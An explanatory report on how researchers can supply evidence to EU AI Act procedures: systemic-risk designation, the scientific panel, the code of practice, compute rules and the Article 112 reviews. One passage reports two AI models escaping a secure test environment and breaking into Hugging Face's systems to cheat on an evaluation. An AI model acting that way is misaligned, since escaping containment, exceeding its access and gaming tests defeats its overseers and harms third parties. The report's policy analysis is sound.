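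In one of the Joint Research Centre's six studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue for doing so. They are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against some policy, or reinforces gender stereotypes in its stories, may influence each user only slightly, but across millions of users the effect could alter public opinion, even if the model is not very capable. They think such harms are probably less severe than the catastrophes people fear from frontier models, but almost certainly happening already.

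Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Reading an article that a model wrote doesn't count, since otherwise every major model would reach every internet user. Under their proposal, companies that host a model would report each month how many users had sent it more than some small number of requests, and the enforcement authority would add up the reports. Counting is harder when businesses connect to the model through a programming interface, because one registered customer may run an app with a million users. That customer would report the app's users separately. Some people would be counted twice, but the researchers consider this double counting negligible.

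They suggest that reach should matter only when a model has millions of users, a very different scale from 10,000 business customers. Nobody can calibrate that threshold yet, because there is little public information on how many people use each model and even less on how many of those users are in the EU. They would start requiring reports of user numbers several months before setting a threshold, but leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

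Röttger and colleagues reject most of the evidence that an outsider could gather. Downloads, search volumes, news coverage and social media mentions measure popularity but don't show how many Europeans used a given model in a given month. Surveys fail because the Act regulates models, and people who know that they use ChatGPT usually don't know which model answered them. A researcher without access to a provider's records would do better to study the effects of wide use, for example with an experiment on whether conversations with a particular model change people's political views. If the provider's own figures then showed that millions of people used the model, the experiment would help to establish its impact.

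### Evidence from safety tests

Most benchmarks measure what a model can do, while safety benchmarks measure how readily it does harmful things, such as answering a request for help with a weapon. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another of the six studies, Vanschoren (2025) proposes using both kinds of test to inform classification, because a model behind the frontier may still be dangerous in one area.

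Because safety tests are expensive, Vanschoren proposes running them in two stages. Every general-purpose model would take inexpensive tests of general capability and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above a minimum, raised a red flag or were meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis would then take detailed tests for specific dangers. This design partly defeats its purpose, because a model with modest general ability but unusual skill in biology could miss the detailed tests, leaving that skill untested.

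Vanschoren considers tests for cybersecurity fairly mature and tests for manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage. One survey found 144 safety datasets, but many cover very specific problems, and many contain questions that language models wrote. Such questions can be unreliable. On AI Luminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of hazard, many models failed more than 10% of the time.

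A failure rate like that fits poorly into Annex XIII, which refers to evaluations of a model's *capabilities*. A high rate of harmful answers suggests that the provider trained the model carelessly, but even a very weak model can give harmful answers often. An experiment in which novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model fits better, because it measures what the model enables people to do. Adding a frontier model for comparison would improve the experiment further.

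### Contesting a classification and changing the criteria

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, which rules out an old study that the provider overlooked. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. But the standard is relative, so a provider whose model was designated for matching the frontier may only have to wait until the model falls behind. A fresh comparison with newer models would then be a new reason.

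Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption when they notify the Commission. They can use actual or forecast benchmark results, but the guidelines require arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone must keep managing. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

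Outside evidence can matter even after a provider has won such an argument, because the Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change substantially or the provider's information turns out to have been incomplete or misleading. For example, if a company forecast mediocre scores and independent testers later found that the model performed like the leading ones, their results would be a reason to reopen the case. The reason would be stronger if the results suggested that the company had not tried hard to bring out the model's abilities.

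The Commission can also change the criteria themselves, since Article 52(4) empowers it to amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating the criteria", through the same delegated-act procedure that applies to the compute threshold. Article 51(3) ties changes in the threshold to the state of the art, but Article 52(4) sets no such condition, so evidence that a criterion picks out the wrong models would be relevant. For instance, provider data showing that dozens of outdated models have more than 10,000 business users would support a higher number. It is less clear whether "updating" would allow the Commission to add a new criterion, such as a tendency to cause harm. A quick decision is unlikely, since Bertuzzi reported in February 2026 that the Commission had moved the designation criteria down its list of priorities.

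### Alerts from the scientific panel

Under Article 90, only the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert. It can do so when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a point of contact at the provider. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself.

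Nobody has to act on an alert, but after informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or require the provider to reduce the risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its global turnover, as Stan reported. The Commission can do all of this without an alert, so an alert is useful mainly because a body of independent experts has put its reasons in writing, which makes inaction harder to defend.

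The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, in a personal capacity. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published two days later, mentions neither an alert nor a designation. This is weak evidence that neither had occurred, because the AI Office briefed the panel on its first enforcement actions at that meeting. A designated model should also appear on the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date.

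The panel has already had some influence without a formal alert. Stan reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The panel held a special meeting with the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, on 9 October. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, which probably include the July one. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result.

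The Act gives outside researchers no formal right to submit findings to the panel. They can write to its members, who can propose topics for its work. At the November meeting the panel discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so members are most likely to read findings in those areas. According to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. Reports made through these go to the AI Office, which can investigate without involving the panel.

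To support an alert, a finding has to concern a particular model and an identifiable risk. A reproducible test in which a named model escapes a standard sandbox would qualify if the researchers also explained how the failure could affect people or infrastructure in the EU. A paper arguing that autonomous agents are becoming harder to control would be too general, although it might lead the panel to look for a particular model with that problem.

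### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Its three chapters set out measures that providers can use to show they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55, including the duty of providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. A change to the code can therefore alter what leading companies do without an amendment to the Act.

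Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage reviews and updates of the code where appropriate, particularly as technical standards emerge, but the article sets no interval for them. The July 2026 omnibus, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, changed who assesses whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Previously the AI Office and the AI Board did this jointly. Now the Commission does it, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The Commission and the Board must still regularly monitor whether signatories achieve the code's objectives. The new text drops the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU, but Article 56 still lets the Commission impose common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds the code inadequate.

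Evidence that the code of practice is inadequate could strongly influence its review. Researchers could check the risk assessments that signatories publish against later incidents. If several companies had followed the code and still missed the same kind of failure, the code would arguably not be achieving its objectives. The finding would be more useful if it identified the measure that failed. A proposal to make providers compensate workers who lose their jobs to AI would fall outside the review, however good the evidence, because Articles 53 and 55 contain no such duty.

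Risks that come from a model's reach are a borderline case. Röttger and colleagues found that in the code's third draft, all four risks that providers always had to assess came from frontier capabilities, while risks to democratic processes and from discrimination were listed for further consideration. They concluded that most of the duties could also apply to bias, so a finding about bias could support adding it to the risks that providers must always assess. However, the drafters had deliberately limited that list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and anyone proposing the change would have to answer their reasons for doing so.

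Researchers can also influence how companies apply the code as it stands. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers one commitment, on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The code divides this work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets the wording in light of related law and the code's purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a checklist.

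Signatories have a more direct channel, the Signatory Taskforce, where they discuss how to apply the code. The AI Office chairs it. Outside researchers are not members, so they depend on invitations from the Office. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals for an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to that of employees. The AI Office will choose participants based on their proposals and combine the submissions into a document for discussion.

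The call's questions are practical, such as what access evaluators need, how long they should stay and when a company may delay or redact their findings. The call particularly welcomes people who have carried out embedded evaluations or are about to. A record of which documents evaluators asked for, which they received and what they missed as a result would answer the questions well. A general case for more transparency would add little, because the AI Office is already working on the details. The call builds on the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators that came out of an earlier workshop.

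### Guidelines and the counting of compute

The July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models are the quickest of these instruments to change. The Commission has promised to review them "as necessary", in light of developments in technology, society and the market, but has set no interval. A revision will probably move at a similar pace to the first version. The public consultation on that version ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025, member states saw a draft on 30 June, and the Commission issued the final text on 18 July. Researchers had one month to submit evidence, so they would have needed it almost ready when the consultation opened.

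The consultation changed at least one number, the compute figure for deciding when a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission had proposed a lower figure, and its reference examples included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. It raised the figure to 10^23 after deciding that these models were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The Commission is still looking for other ways to assess generality that small companies can use easily, and has suggested that benchmarks might work. A cheap test that separates general from narrow models more reliably than compute does would therefore be useful.

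The guidelines cannot alter the 10^25 threshold for systemic-risk models, but an annex to them explains what goes into the total. Suppose a company uses 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 10^24 to generate synthetic training data:

8.5 × 10^24 + 10^24 + 10^24 = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is over the threshold only if the synthetic data is counted; without it, the total is 9.5 × 10^24. A revised counting rule could therefore move models near the threshold above or below it without a delegated act.

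Deciding where one model ends and the next begins has a similar effect. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a provider pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds rounds of training that each use a tenth as much, the third round takes the total to 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold of 10^25. The guidelines therefore tell providers to keep monitoring the total. Measurements of how much compute companies now spend after pre-training would show how many models are likely to exceed the threshold this way. A complaint that the threshold is too low would be irrelevant to the guidelines, because the Act sets it.

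The guidelines use a different rule when one company modifies another's model. The second company generally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP, far more than most companies could afford. Yet fine-tuning with much less compute can change a model considerably.

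Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. They would test each model on tasks of graded difficulty to find its level in four broad cognitive domains, then add up the differences:

distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

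Here a₁ to a₄ are the original model's levels and b₁ to b₄ are the modified model's. If a modification raises one level by 2 and leaves the rest unchanged, the distance is 2. The distance is also 2 if it raises all four levels by 0.5, although the large gain in one domain may be much more dangerous than the slight general improvement.

Their alternative compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

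similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and are otherwise independent, they will choose the same option about 81% of the time. If they instead agree on 95% of questions, their similarity is about 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. This method can detect a change in one field, such as virology, if the questions cover that field.

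Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the distance between capability levels, because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. That is reasonable for deciding whether a model is new. For systemic risk, comparing answers seems more useful, since a modification that adds dangerous knowledge in one field may barely affect the model's general abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that modifications can change a model's risks but do not address the issue.

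Running such tests on every modified model would be burdensome, so they also outline experiments to test whether a simpler measure, such as the compute used, predicts the change in behaviour. Researchers would apply one method of modification at several strengths to several models and measure the results. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that adding abilities to a model is much harder than removing them, so a single compute threshold may be too low for some modifications and far too high for others.

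Experiments of this kind could show the Commission whether one third is a sensible figure. They would have to cover the methods that companies commonly use and record the compute for each. A single example of a model that changed dramatically after fine-tuning with little compute would show that exceptions exist, but the Commission could accept exceptions without changing the threshold. Even with complete results, the Commission would still have to decide how much change makes a model new, which Pacchiardi and colleagues regard as a matter of policy and law.

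## Contributing to the EU's scheduled reviews

The Commission can decide when to revisit the compute threshold, the designation criteria and its guidelines, but its reviews under Article 112 of the AI Act have fixed dates. So far it has completed one of them, the first yearly review of the prohibitions in Article 5 and the high-risk uses in Annex III. It published the resulting *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234) on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

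### Two lists, two legal tests

The Commission can change Annex III by delegated act, whereas a new prohibition needs legislation. Article 7 sets the test for adding or modifying a use. The AI system must be intended for one of the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of uses already listed. The Commission considers factors including the system's purpose, its likely extent of use, the data it processes and the harm it has caused or could cause. It must consider both severity and probability, but has some discretion in weighing them.

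The first report describes this standard as "a demonstrable and comparable risk" and adds that novelty or public concern alone cannot meet it. If a study found that tenant-screening software wrongly rejects 5% of applicants, it would establish a harm, but the Commission would still need to know whether that harm is as serious as the harm from a listed use, such as credit scoring. A study that measured how often both kinds of software wrongly refuse applicants, and how much those refusals harm them, would address the test directly.

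To remove a use from the high-risk list, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. A company that wants its product off the list therefore needs more than a good safety record. If the record is good because the company follows the high-risk requirements, lifting those requirements might bring the risk back.

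The Act contains no equivalent test for Article 5, so the Commission inferred one from the purpose of the prohibitions. Under this test, a new or emerging practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, fall outside the existing prohibitions, and be especially harmful and abusive. Other EU legislation must also leave a gap.

The condition about other legislation is hard to meet because the EU has a lot of it. Someone who wants to ban a type of manipulative app has to explain why the existing prohibition on manipulation does not cover it, and why consumer law, data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, do not deal with it adequately. The Commission does accept that these laws approach a problem from different angles and may not cover all of it. Evidence that regulators have tried to use these laws and failed would probably be more persuasive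 than another demonstration of the harm.

### What the Commission looked at

The Commission drew on three main sources for the first report: the member states, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents.

The AI Office consulted the member states in May and June 2025, through subgroups of the AI Board. Most of the governments present saw no need to amend Article 5, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many took the same view of Annex III, and seven did so in writing. Their main reason was that it was too early to tell. The prohibitions had applied only since February 2025, the rules for enforcing them would not apply until August 2026, and the high-risk requirements did not apply yet. This is a good reason to wait for more experience, but it doesn't show that the lists are right.

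The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and received 547 responses. It mainly covered how to implement the rules on high-risk systems, but it included several questions about amending the two lists. A researcher waiting for a consultation on prohibited practices could easily have missed it.

Companies sent 150 of the responses, associations 93 and civil society organisations 56. Research bodies sent 24 (11 from research institutes, seven from universities and six from think tanks), and academics responding as individuals sent 28. These last two groups together sent less than a tenth of the total. However, the number of responses from a group is a poor guide to its influence, because the Commission assessed the suggestions against its legal criteria.

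Just over 10% of respondents proposed additional prohibitions, and around 20% wanted to extend Annex III or questioned whether it needed new areas. The Commission reported that many others considered the existing lists adequate, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied, so that finding is a very poor measure of opinion.

For evidence of actual harm, the Commission relied mainly on the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor uses AI to collect incidents from public sources, chiefly the news. It recorded 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. Officials sorted these into six categories:

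- incidents outside the Act's scope
- incidents that the rules for regulated products in Annex I probably address
- incidents that the transparency rules in Article 50 probably address
- hypothetical risks that had caused no harm when reported
- incidents that the prohibitions in Article 5 may address
- incidents that Annex III may address

Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on data protection and copyright. About 10% involved regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Officials closely analysed only two categories, which made up around 30% of the total, or roughly 1,100 incidents. About two thirds of these concerned prohibited or similar practices.

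The Commission acknowledged that the monitor's entries are short, incomplete and often about events outside Europe. It therefore wrote of a "substantial part" or a "small part" in most of its findings rather than giving precise proportions. The monitor is also built from news reports, so it tends to miss harms that journalists rarely cover, a bias the Commission did not discuss. Journalists are likely to report a fake nude image of a celebrity, but a family that software wrongly flags for benefit fraud may never learn that software was involved. Researchers who document such under-reported harms can therefore supply evidence the monitor lacks.

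The exclusion of hypothetical risks matters more for research on advanced AI. Officials considered only damage that had happened or was reasonably likely to result from an incident. Article 7 is broader because it counts potential harm as well as harm that has occurred. If a laboratory test showed that software for managing a power grid would fail dangerously in a heatwave, the result would be relevant under Article 7 but would not appear in an analysis of past incidents. The researchers would have to submit it in a consultation or persuade a member state to raise it.

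The evidence was also old when the report came out. The incident data stopped at the end of May 2025, although the report cites a policy document from November 2025. The report says a fuller assessment of the prohibitions will be possible once they have applied for at least a year, but they had already applied for that long when the Commission published it.

### How it sorted the suggestions

The Commission set aside many suggestions because the Act already covered them through a prohibition, a high-risk classification or a transparency rule. It rejected others because the practice did not seem harmful enough to prohibit. These included proposals to ban AI in migration management, voice clones in consumer applications and AI-generated personas in political messaging. It also decided that certain systems used in livestock farming posed less risk than the uses in Annex III. Where it was unclear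 whether the annex already covered a use, the Commission often left the question to its forthcoming guidelines on high-risk classification.

The Commission gave a lack of evidence as its reason in only a few cases. One concerned emotion recognition, which the Act prohibits in workplaces and schools and classifies as high-risk elsewhere. Several respondents wanted to extend the prohibition to other sensitive settings, such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a "lack of empirical evidence" that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights.

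Nobody could have supplied direct evidence of that, because the high-risk rules were not yet in force. Until they start in December 2027, the best available evidence is indirect. Researchers could test whether the software misreads people so often that documentation and human oversight cannot make it safe, or they could study places where similar safeguards already apply.

Better evidence could have made more difference to two suggestions from member states. The Commission found limited evidence of high risk, and no recorded incidents, for AI that personalises learning for people studying on their own. It found "scant evidence" that a high-risk classification was justified for AI that helps public authorities decide on applications for driving licences, firearms licences or permits to handle explosives, and it flagged these systems for further monitoring.

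The table lists the main subjects that the Commission flagged.

| Subject | Who or what raised it | The Commission's position |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | Respondents and incident data | Article 5 does not cover these systems, which may be a gap |
| AI intended to create or spread malware | One member state | Other EU laws seem sufficient |
| Emotion recognition in settings such as migration | Respondents | No evidence that the high-risk rules are inadequate |
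| Manipulative or addictive design | Respondents | Existing prohibitions cover the worst cases, and other laws may cover more |
| Scams and financial fraud | Respondents and incident data | Existing prohibitions may apply if the financial harm is significant |
| Companion and therapy chatbots | One member state and respondents | Existing rules cover some of them, and the rest need monitoring |
| Licences and permits | One member state | Too little evidence of high risk |
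| Social benefits, tenant screening, insurance and emergency decisions | Respondents | Guidelines may clarify some cases, and data on actual harm is needed |
| Debt collection | Respondents | Extent of use and harm to vulnerable consumers need monitoring |
| Critical infrastructure beyond safety components | Respondents | Extent of use and harm need monitoring |
| Political disinformation | Incident data | Other rules cover part of the problem, and guidelines may clarify the rest |

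This is the closest the Commission has come to publishing a list of the evidence it wants. It promised to give these subjects particular attention in the next assessment, and for some of them it described the evidence it lacks. On scams, for example, it wants to see how member states interpret "significant" financial harm. It also noted that a prohibition would apply only if there were a plausible causal link between the AI system and the loss. A study of fraud cases would address both points if it recorded how much each victim lost and whether a cloned voice or fake video had persuaded them to pay.

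Companion chatbots are a harder case. The Commission says that medical device law covers a chatbot marketed to treat a condition, that the prohibitions may cover one that manipulates its users, and that one with emotion recognition may be high-risk. Ordinary "wellbeing" chatbots can affect someone's mental health without fitting any of these descriptions. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, considered this the most revealing part of the report. He wrote that therapy chatbots have caused documented deaths in Europe and still fall outside the high-risk rules.

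More evidence of harm might not solve this problem. None of the eight areas in Annex III obviously includes emotional support, and the Commission cannot add a ninth by delegated act. A companion that people use for conversation fits poorly under essential services, the existing area that arguably includes mental health care. The yearly review does not cover the list of areas, and the Commission does not have to assess it until August 2028.

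A researcher with findings on companion chatbots has to decide which change to argue for. Evidence that a product exploits lonely users and causes them significant harm could help show that an existing prohibition applies. Evidence that even well-designed companions harm a small share of users would better support adding a new area.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The first report found a likely gap in Article 5 on sexual deepfakes, and legislators then filled it. This has happened with no other subject, so sexual deepfakes are the best test so far of whether the yearly review can lead to a change in the law.

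Article 5 already prohibited AI systems that use manipulation or exploit people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour in harmful ways. The Commission reasoned that neither prohibition covered an app that generates a nude image of someone from an ordinary photograph, because the app does not manipulate that person into doing anything.

Officials had relevant evidence by July 2025, when the consultation closed. If the review had met its August deadline, this finding could have been public before the Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November. But *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the review was still unfinished on 11 March 2026. By then, the Commission had written to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of Parliament, that the existing prohibitions did not cover sexual deepfakes. Lawmakers and governments were already pushing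 to add an explicit ban to the omnibus.

Negotiators reached a political agreement on the omnibus on 7 May, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The first report followed 13 days later. It called the gap "potential" and proposed further analysis. A footnote still described the omnibus as under negotiation, so officials had evidently written at least part of the text before the deal.

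Parliament approved the agreement on 16 June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council did so on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed Regulation 2026/1744 on 8 July, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

These dates suggest that the published review followed the change and did not drive it. The regulation's preamble supports this reading, since it mentions the duty to keep Article 5 under review but attributes the ban to technological and social developments and does not cite the report. The Commission's analysis may still have helped the case for the ban. Its letter to Lagodinsky made the same legal point as the report, and a new ban would have been harder to argue for if the Commission had maintained that the existing ones were enough. However, officials could have written that letter without a yearly review.

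The ban depended on a bill that was already moving through Parliament and the Council. In early 2026, someone with good evidence on sexual deepfakes would have done better to send it to the negotiators than to wait for the next review.

### Evidence on how the ban works

The new ban covers only child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not given explicit consent. A company cannot put a system on the market whose purpose is to produce such material. Nor can it put a general image generator on the market if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of creating the material.

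Several of these legal terms depend on facts that researchers can measure. Under the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Researchers can measure how often a system produces the material despite its safeguards, and how much effort it takes to remove those safeguards. Openly released models are an especially difficult case because anyone can modify a copy. If a small, freely available add-on disabled a model's safeguards in a few minutes, the Commission would have to decide whether using the add-on amounts to significant technical modification.

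The Commission is now taking comments on this question and others. *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), from the Swedish technology news site Techkoll, reported that the Commission had opened a consultation on draft guidelines for the ban, with comments due by 8 January 2027. Evidence on how well particular safeguards work fits this consultation better than the yearly review, because the guidelines will explain how to apply an existing prohibition.

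Such tests also raise legal questions. Researchers can avoid the problem of consent by using images of adults who have agreed to their use in the study. For child sexual abuse material, the preamble allows for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, only where national law provides a defence. Researchers should get legal advice before designing such a test.

An audit published in October 2026 shows how outside evidence could inform the next review of Article 5. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six women in the Parliament.

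The phrase "associated with" is broad here. Only eight members appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. For 22, the audit found pages that placed a link to an image-generating app beside the member's biography, portrait or social media accounts. The largest group was 37 members whose names appeared in search results, even though the material might have been removed or never have existed. Some members were in more than one group. The audit is strong evidence that many female politicians are targets, but much weaker evidence of how many deepfakes are in circulation.

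The finding about link pages is probably the most useful for a review of Article 5. The website that hosts such a page may not supply or use an AI system, so the new ban may not reach it. Shultz and colleagues also address the Commission's condition about other legislation, pointing out that EU rules depend on victims finding and reporting the material, and that the strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms although most of the material is on small sites. The EU also sets no fixed deadline for removal, while new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom require it within 48 hours.

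Several of their recommendations, such as giving app stores, payment companies and domain registrars their own duties, would need changes to other laws, which the yearly review cannot directly produce. Researchers who submit a broad policy paper to the Commission could save officials some work by separating the proposals that could fit within Article 5 from the rest.

### The 2026 assessment

The Commission wrote in May that its next yearly assessment was due in 2026. By early December it did not appear to have published the assessment or opened a consultation for it. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes a meeting on 18 November where member states shared their experience of dealing with prohibited practices, but does not mention the assessment. The Commission may still be working on it internally, since the consultation with member states for the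 first report took place in subgroups of the Board.

The Commission intends the AI Office to gather evidence this time by working with the AI Board and national authorities, and by consulting existing networks of national contacts where appropriate. The first report contains no promise of another public consultation. However, Article 112 requires the AI Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology", so outsiders will probably have some opportunity to contribute.

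National authorities may be the better channel in the meantime. The Commission encouraged the authorities that supervise AI products to use their enforcement experience to look for harmful practices that the two lists miss. If a researcher gave a national authority a well-documented case, the authority might include it in its findings to the Commission. In the first review, one member state's suggestion was enough to put malware and licensing systems on the list for monitoring.

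The Advisory Forum, which represents companies and non-commercial groups and advises the Commission, is another possible channel. At the Forum's meeting on 16 November 2026, the AI Office presented topics on which it wanted advice, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. AI companions are also on the Commission's monitoring list. Forum members now have a reason to read new research on companions, though the discussion does not show that the Commission plans to regulate them more strictly.

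### The evaluations due by 2028, 2029 and 2031

The table shows the broader evaluations that Article 112 requires, with dates from the European Commission's published text of the article. The last column shows how often the Commission must repeat each one.

| Due by | Subject | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | The areas in Annex III, the systems that need extra transparency measures, and the supervision and governance system | Every four years |
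| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office works well and has enough powers and resources | No date set |
| 2 August 2028 | Progress on standards for developing general-purpose models energy-efficiently | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk | Every three years |
| 2 August 2029 | The Act as a whole, including the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency | Every four years |
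| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement in the first years of application | No date set |

Evidence that Annex III lacks a whole area, such as emotional support, fits best in the first evaluation in the table. In its report on that evaluation, the Commission must also pay specific attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines that member states have imposed, technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market. Much of the evidence on these topics is administrative, so a survey of how many technical experts each national authority employs could be very useful, even though it would produce no new findings about AI.

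Research on the most capable models fits this evaluation less well, because the areas in Annex III concern uses of AI. None of the reports due in 2028 separately covers the duties of companies that develop systemic-risk models. The closest match is the evaluation of the AI Office, which supervises those companies. Evidence that the Office could not investigate serious incidents quickly enough, or could not run the necessary tests itself, would be directly relevant to whether it needs more staff or stronger powers.

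The 2029 evaluation is the first that must cover the whole Act, including the rules on systemic-risk models. It would be the place to show that companies had followed those rules and still failed to prevent the kinds of harm the rules address. The Commission must attach a proposal for amendments "where appropriate". It can propose amendments earlier, but it has no specific duty to assess how well these rules work before that evaluation.

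The 2031 report concentrates on enforcement. It goes to Parliament and the Council, and also to the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that represents employers, workers and other groups. The Commission will again consider whether the EU needs a separate agency for AI. By then it should have a record of investigations and fines to study, which it will mostly lack for the 2028 and 2029 evaluations.

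The omnibus made that shortage worse by postponing the high-risk requirements without changing the dates in Article 112. If the Commission meets its first deadline, the Annex III requirements will have applied for eight months at most, and those for AI in regulated products will start on the day the report is due. Even by the 2029 evaluation, the Annex III requirements will have applied for only 20 months. The Commission may well conclude, as it did in 2026, that it is too early to tell.

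Researchers can partly make up for this by collecting data before the requirements take effect. To find out whether the requirements reduce discrimination in hiring, for instance, they need to know how much discrimination the software caused beforehand, and nobody can measure that properly after companies have changed their products. A study that measured the same hiring tools in 2027 and 2029 would be stronger if it also included similar tools outside the EU, since hiring software may improve for reasons unrelated to the Act.

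### How the Commission usually evaluates a law

Article 112 does not specify the steps of these larger evaluations. For a law of this importance, the Commission would normally follow the general procedure for evaluating EU laws in its 2021 Better Regulation guidelines.

An evaluation usually begins with a call for evidence, a short document that describes the law and the questions the Commission plans to examine. The public normally has four weeks to respond. A longer public consultation, usually of 12 weeks, may run at the same time or follow later. The Commission often hires a contractor to collect data, interview companies and authorities, and write a supporting study. Officials then present their analysis in a staff working document, and the Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of some evaluations before publication. If the Commission wants to change the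 law, it normally prepares an impact assessment that compares the options.

The guidelines set five criteria. Effectiveness is whether the law has achieved its objectives, and efficiency is whether its benefits justify its costs. Relevance is whether the objectives still match current needs. Coherence is whether the law works well with other legislation, and EU added value is whether it achieves more than member states could alone.

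Evidence about AI risk bears mainly on effectiveness and relevance. If companies' risk assessments failed to anticipate several serious incidents, that would suggest the rules are not very effective. A new dangerous capability that no rule addresses would call their relevance into question. Companies will probably supply plenty of evidence about costs, because they know their costs and have a reason to report them. The harm that the Act has prevented is much harder to estimate reliably, so the assessment of efficiency could easily become one-sided.

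Researchers can usefully answer the call for evidence even before their results are ready, because officials and contractors are still deciding what to measure. A short response can point them to a planned dataset or a question they have overlooked. The first yearly review is a poor guide to how the larger evaluations will run, because it was a lighter exercise, with a few questions inside a six-week consultation on another subject.

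### An amendment before the first evaluation

Legislators can change the AI Act without waiting for any of these reports, as they did with the omnibus. The Commission proposed it 15 months after the Act entered into force, and it became law two years before the first of the larger evaluations is due. It postponed most of the high-risk requirements, prohibited a new practice and gave the AI Office wider powers, all without a formal evaluation of the Act.

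The evidence behind these changes was mostly about readiness to comply. According to the preamble, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities, so companies faced a heavier burden than expected. This was a reasonable case for delay, but it had little to do with how dangerous high-risk systems are. The postponed requirements had not yet applied to any company.

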